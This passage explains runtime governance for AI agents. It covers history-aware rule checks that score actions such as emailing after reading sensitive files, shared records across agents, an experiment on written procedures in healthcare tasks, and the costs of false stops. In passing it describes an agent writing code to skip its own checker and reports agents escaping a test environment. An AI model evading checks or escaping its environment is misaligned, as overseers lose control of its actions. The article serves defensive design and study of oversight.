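Organisations can deny an agent permission to send email, but many agents need both to send email and to read confidential files. The danger arises when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an email. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that organisations should check each action before it happens, taking into account what the agent has already done.

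They write a rule as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that gives the probability that an agent's proposed action would break the rule. A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the list of steps it has taken so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. An ordinary permission uses only A and the type of action, so its result doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

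One of their rules deals with leaks. Each piece of data has a sensitivity, which the bank might rate on a scale up to 10. If the agent proposes to send anything outside, the score is the highest sensitivity of any data it has read so far, divided by the top of the scale.

| Step | Proposed action | Permissions alone | With the earlier steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read a customer's file, sensitivity 8 | Allowed | 0, allowed |
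| 2 | Look up a debt adviser's address | Allowed | 0, allowed |
| 3 | Email the adviser | Allowed | 0.8, wait for a person's approval |

If the agent had emailed the adviser without reading the file, the score would have been 0. The software can avoid rereading the whole history each time by keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

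The shared record matters when several agents are involved. A bank may have to keep staff who advise on a takeover apart from staff who trade shares. If the advisers' agent reads about the deal and then asks the traders' agent for help, each agent may be acting within its own permissions, and the bank can detect the breach only from a record that covers both.

Not every rule needs this machinery. A plain restriction on the token would have saved PocketOS's database, and it would have taken less work and been harder to get around. Kaptein and colleagues' list includes rules that software can check once before a task starts, such as a requirement that the agent have a registered owner. Another rule applies the fingerprint check to the agent's definition, though this misses an agent that rewrites itself mid-task.

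It also matters where the check runs. If the agent's own software does the checking, an agent that can write code may write a program that skips it. Even an outside checker may detect only that the agent ran a script, not that the script deletes something. Crane therefore wants hosting companies to enforce limits where commands arrive. The FCA found trading firms doing something similar, with a gateway that blocks any order that breaches a limit.

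Kaptein and colleagues want the checker to block everything if it breaks down, at least where regulations require a guarantee. This is safer than letting agents run unchecked, but it makes the checker another system that nobody can switch off, so it needs a backup.

Their paper presents no experiments, and two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a checker of this kind. All three acknowledge that the checker's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities. They also assume that agents don't plan ways around the checker, which seemed more reasonable in March 2026 than after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July.

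### Testing written procedures

A weaker measure is to give an agent a written procedure and rely on the agent to follow it. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, September 2026) provides some experimental evidence on this from 75 simulated tasks in healthcare administration. In a prior authorisation task, for example, the agent prepares a doctor's request for an insurer to approve a treatment. After each task, software checks the records the agent left, and the agent passes only if it did everything required.

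Johnson and Naimi ran each model with and without a procedure of about 5,200 characters, and changed nothing else. The procedure covered planning, checking and which decisions to leave to people.

| Model | Type of task | Passed without procedure | Passed with procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Insurer's review of treatment | 8% | 16% |
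| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prior authorisation | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Care management | 25% | 8% |

The procedure helped some models on some tasks, but in other cases it had no effect or did harm. Gemini's average score on the insurer's reviews fell by about a quarter of the maximum score. Qwen3.6, a smaller model, passed 2 times out of 20 without the procedure and once with it, but 4 times when it was instead given a single sentence telling it to reread everything it had written to the records. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure takes up some of the limited capacity that a weaker model needs for the task.

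Each percentage in the table is based on only 24 or 25 tasks, which the model attempted once each, so the rise from 24 to 40 per cent is a difference of four tasks. When the researchers repeated five borderline tasks, two results changed.

In some tasks, a tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back, and one model always followed the recommendation. Telling the model that it was allowed to disagree changed nothing. The researchers then noticed that their own procedure urged the agent to see every case through to the end. When they rewrote that paragraph so that refusing, gathering more information and asking a person all counted as finishing, the score on the task that had been hardest to fix rose from 0 to full marks. This was a single task, but managers can easily check whether their own instructions push an agent to carry on.

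The study measured completed work, not harm prevented, and it did not test human approval or blocks that an agent cannot ignore. Its mixed results are therefore not evidence against enforced limits, but they are a reason to test a longer set of instructions on the model and the work in question before counting it as a safeguard.

### The cost of false stops

An automatic limit will sometimes stop a process that is working properly. Suppose the bank is choosing between two daily caps for its refund agent. On busy days when nothing is wrong, a £5,000 cap would stop the agent ten times a year, and a £20,000 cap would stop it once in five years. Each false stop costs £2,000 in delays and staff time. Suppose also that each real fault costs the full amount of the cap before the agent stops.

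| Real faults | Yearly cost with £5,000 cap | Yearly cost with £20,000 cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One every two years | £22,500 | £10,400 |
| Four a year | £40,000 | £80,400 |

The lower cap is cheaper only if the bank expects more than about 1.3 real faults a year. The bank might therefore start a new agent on the lower cap and raise the cap after some months without trouble, but it should lower the cap again when it changes the agent.

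Adding rules also adds false stops. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of separate rules by the formula

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …,

which gives the chance that an action breaks at least one rule, provided that the rules are independent. If ten rules each give a harmless email a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, and the software may block an email that no single rule would have stopped. They recommend running a new rule for a while in a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The bank can then count the false stops in advance, though the rule protects nobody in the meantime.

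Asking a person to approve doubtful actions is less restrictive than blocking them, but the requests can become too numerous to read. Kaptein and colleagues point out that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the EU AI Act's human oversight rules but defeat their purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) go further in *Regulating AI Agents* and argue that the Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

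Stopping a process by mistake does less harm if the shutdown is limited to the part that seems faulty. Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US listed shares, while its faulty router handled only 1 per cent or slightly more. Disconnecting the whole firm would have hurt many customers who had nothing to do with the fault. Staff who could disconnect that router alone would have risked much less by acting before they were sure.

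Delaying some actions does less harm than blocking them. Keeping a deleted database for 48 hours takes only a little storage, and a legitimate deletion still goes through. The same delay would be useless for share orders because prices may change within a second, so a trading firm has to rely on caps and accept that they will sometimes stop good trades.
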